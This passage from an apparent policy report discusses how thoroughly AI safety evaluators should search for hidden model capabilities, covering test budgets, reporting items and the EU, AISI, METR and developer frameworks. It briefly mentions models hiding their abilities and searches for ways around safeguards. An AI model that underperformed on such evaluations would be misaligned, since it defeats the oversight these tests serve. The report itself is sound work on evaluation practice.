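Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading an AI safety evaluation the way scientists read a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In this evaluation, the researchers measured whether experts approve of written protocols. Even with a perfect grader, that would support a claim about the model's knowledge, but not a claim that a novice could carry the protocols out.

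### When the test has to end in two weeks

Developers sometimes give evaluators only a short time to test a model before release. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, which is twice the institute's two weeks. Extra money helps only with work that can run in parallel, so the institute does as much as possible before the model arrives, including testing its search on older models and preparing 32 varied configurations.

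| Business days | Work | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Run the new and old models on the fixed suite with one scaffold, and repair broken tools | 1,000 |
| 3–4 | Test the 32 configurations on 30 shared search tasks | 960 |
| 5–7 | Test the best 8, and 8 new ones written after reading failed runs, on all 75 search tasks | 1,200 |
| 8–9 | Run the best two and the standard configuration 10 times on each held-out task | 1,500 |
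| 10 | Read the important transcripts and write the report | – |

This uses 4,660 runs, less than half the original number. The institute drops the factorial screening. It also drops the long chain of evolved scaffolds, because each round of evolution has to wait for the previous one.

The institute should keep the held-out test, even though skipping it would free two days for more searching, because luck would inflate the only score left to report. The report should state that the search ended because of the deadline. The institute can continue searching after the release and publish an update, but the update would come too late if the developer has released the model's weights.

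### What the report has to contain

Official guidance on reporting covers the configuration that produced a score better than the search that found it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, recommends disclosing the purpose of the test, the methods, the settings, the confidence intervals, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. It does not include the number of configurations tried, the spending on the search or the stopping rule. Readers need those to tell a thorough search from a lucky or half-hearted one. For the 10,000-run plan, the extra entries might look like this:

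| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Space searched | Prompts, scaffolds, tools, reasoning effort and two kinds of memory, up to 50 million tokens per run |
| Left out | Fine-tuning, open internet access, help from a human expert |
| Configurations tried | 82: 2 standard, 20 in screening, 60 in the search |
| Spending by dimension | $15,000 on screening six settings, $35,000 on new scaffolds and their prompts, nothing on fine-tuning |
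| Fixed-suite score | 52%, compared with 41% for the predecessor |
| Searched score on held-out tasks | 46%, compared with 34% for the standard configuration |
| Score against budget | 18% at 2.5 million tokens, 31% at 10 million, 46% at 50 million |
| Baseline search | 44% for the best independently sampled scaffold |
| Stopping rule | 60 scaffolds, set in advance; the budget ended the search |
| Test of the search | Found 7 of 10 hidden abilities |

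The fixed-suite score (52%) is higher than the searched score (46%) because the held-out tasks are harder. Without a run of the standard configuration on those same tasks, a reader might think the search had made the model worse, when it actually gained 12 points. Comparison with the baseline shows that only about 2 of those points came from evolution, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Scores were still rising when the tokens ran out, so the results at different budgets matter most to a reader worried about well-funded attackers.

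Spending needs a separate figure for each dimension because small shortfalls multiply. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how academic papers understate current AI, calculates that an evaluation reaching 95% of what is possible on each of nine independent dimensions reaches 63% overall, and one reaching 90% on each reaches 39%. Real settings interact, so these figures are only illustrative, but an evaluator who perfects the prompts and spends nothing on tools may have neglected the larger gain. Recording that nothing was spent on a dimension is therefore as informative as recording any other amount.

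The institute should not publish the full report, because a scaffold that breaks into networks is useful to criminals. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. The institute can publish every entry in the table and give the winning scaffold only to the developer and other government testers.

### Requirements in official and company documents

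A document can require effort, such as trying certain techniques, or an outcome, such as finding as much as a skilled attacker would. The EU's Code of Practice mostly requires effort. Developers who sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of a model hiding its abilities. Their elicitation must at least match the skills of the relevant misusers and the tools the model will have in normal use. The Code also requires enough computing for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering time to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores. Its appendix on evaluations contains no stopping rule and no measure of whether under-elicitation is low enough.

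The Code also uses fixed suites to help decide when a developer can skip outside evaluation. A model is exempt if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. Among other conditions, it must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. This comparison could wrongly exempt a model that needs a different scaffold to show its abilities. The other conditions reduce that danger, since the developer must also know of no difference likely to increase the risk materially and must allow a safety margin.

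Signing the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. The Commission set August 2026 as the date it could begin enforcing the underlying rules for new models, and August 2027 for existing ones.

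The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s elicitation protocol, published in July 2025, also specifies effort. Its checklist includes choosing a baseline, running a pilot, keeping test data out of the tuning, fixing egregious failures, and reporting negative as well as positive results. Another item is to exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve performance. This resembles a stopping rule, but AISI's published summary gives no test for when a researcher has exhausted them. The best-practice guide from NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, leaves scaffold design to other documents, including METR's.

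Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) concerns propensity. It defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model's response to a given input makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Evaluators need a separate standard for how hard to search for capabilities.

Developers' safety frameworks have often described the goal of an evaluation in terms of what attackers could get from a model. Anthropic's 2024 policy required showing that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from a model, even with enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI aimed to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. Both goals are sensible, but an evaluator whose search has found nothing cannot observe whether it has met them.

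Those texts are also changing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the newer policy as built on flexibility and a "strong argument", which leaves more to the company's judgement. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

Other frameworks tie testing effort to attackers' resources but don't specify how much effort is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that lists fine-tuning, prompt optimisation and multi-agent setups, and requires developers to extrapolate from the resources they used to those of the relevant attackers. The reviewers gave it 75% on this criterion, noting that it could give more detail on the attackers' resources and the amount of computing used for fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's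 *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with the EU Code's elicitation clause. The examples it records, such as flexible token limits and pass@5 scores, are also measures of effort.

An outcome is easier to use when somebody can check it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer can establish that a model meets it by finding a setup that works, but the definition doesn't help them decide when to stop looking if every setup fails.

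Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal for how well a search should perform. The search had to find ways around the company's chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, who earn rewards for doing so. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings with those from bounties held between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October. The test concerned safeguards rather than hidden capabilities, but evaluators could test a search for hidden capabilities in a similar way, by giving outside experts the model and checking whether they find anything the search missed.

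METR's 2024 guidelines contain the clearest stopping rule among these documents, and one of the oldest. Evaluators keep improving the agent on development tasks until they have fixed all spurious failures, such as crashed tools, and have either addressed every major type of failure or addressed the five most important and found that new types keep appearing. They then run the final test and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, a second team tries to prove them wrong.

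METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The limit of five made sense when engineers fixed each problem by hand. It is harder to defend now that a language model can write 60 scaffolds, and new types of failure may mean the agent is getting further into the task. The second team's attempt is easier to defend today because it tests the search whatever method the first team used.

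### A realistic attacker or the best available elicitation

Evaluators disagree about whether to match a realistic attacker's effort or to draw out the most capability that anyone could from a model. Matching the attacker makes the result easier to act on. If a model helps with an attack only after a team of specialists has tuned it for months, restricting it may do little to stop amateurs while depriving defenders of a useful tool. Extra effort also costs money that the evaluator could spend on another threat.

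*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes levels of effort that depend on the attacker. An evaluator might try only prompts that get around refusals when testing for a basic attacker, and could add fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimisation and scaffolds when testing for an expert. The evaluator would record the chosen level before testing. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss an alarming result by deciding afterwards that no realistic attacker would have worked so hard.

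The case for using the best available elicitation is that attackers can use other people's work. Once one expert publishes a scaffold, thousands of amateurs can download it. Computing also gets cheaper. If prices halved every year, a search that costs $100,000 today would cost $12,500 in three years, when people could still be using copies of an open-weight model. METR adds that it is hard to put a limit on what many users will achieve with clever prompts and tools. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to pass by adjusting the model to fail the test's particular tasks.

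The two standards hardly differ for the most capable attackers, because few evaluators can match such attackers. The EU Code, in its definitions for protecting models from theft, describes a non-state hacking operation with the equivalent of ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. The 10,000-run plan costs less than a tenth of that sum, before salaries. An institute worried about such a group would have to use its best methods and still assume that the attackers could do better.

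The choice between using the best available elicitation and matching a realistic attacker matters more for weaker attackers, and it should depend on whether the developer can reverse the release. Nobody can recall open weights, so the evaluator should use the best elicitation and add a margin for future improvements. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse and withdraw access, so matching a realistic attacker is defensible if the evaluator counts every published scaffold as available to that attacker and tests again when better ones appear.
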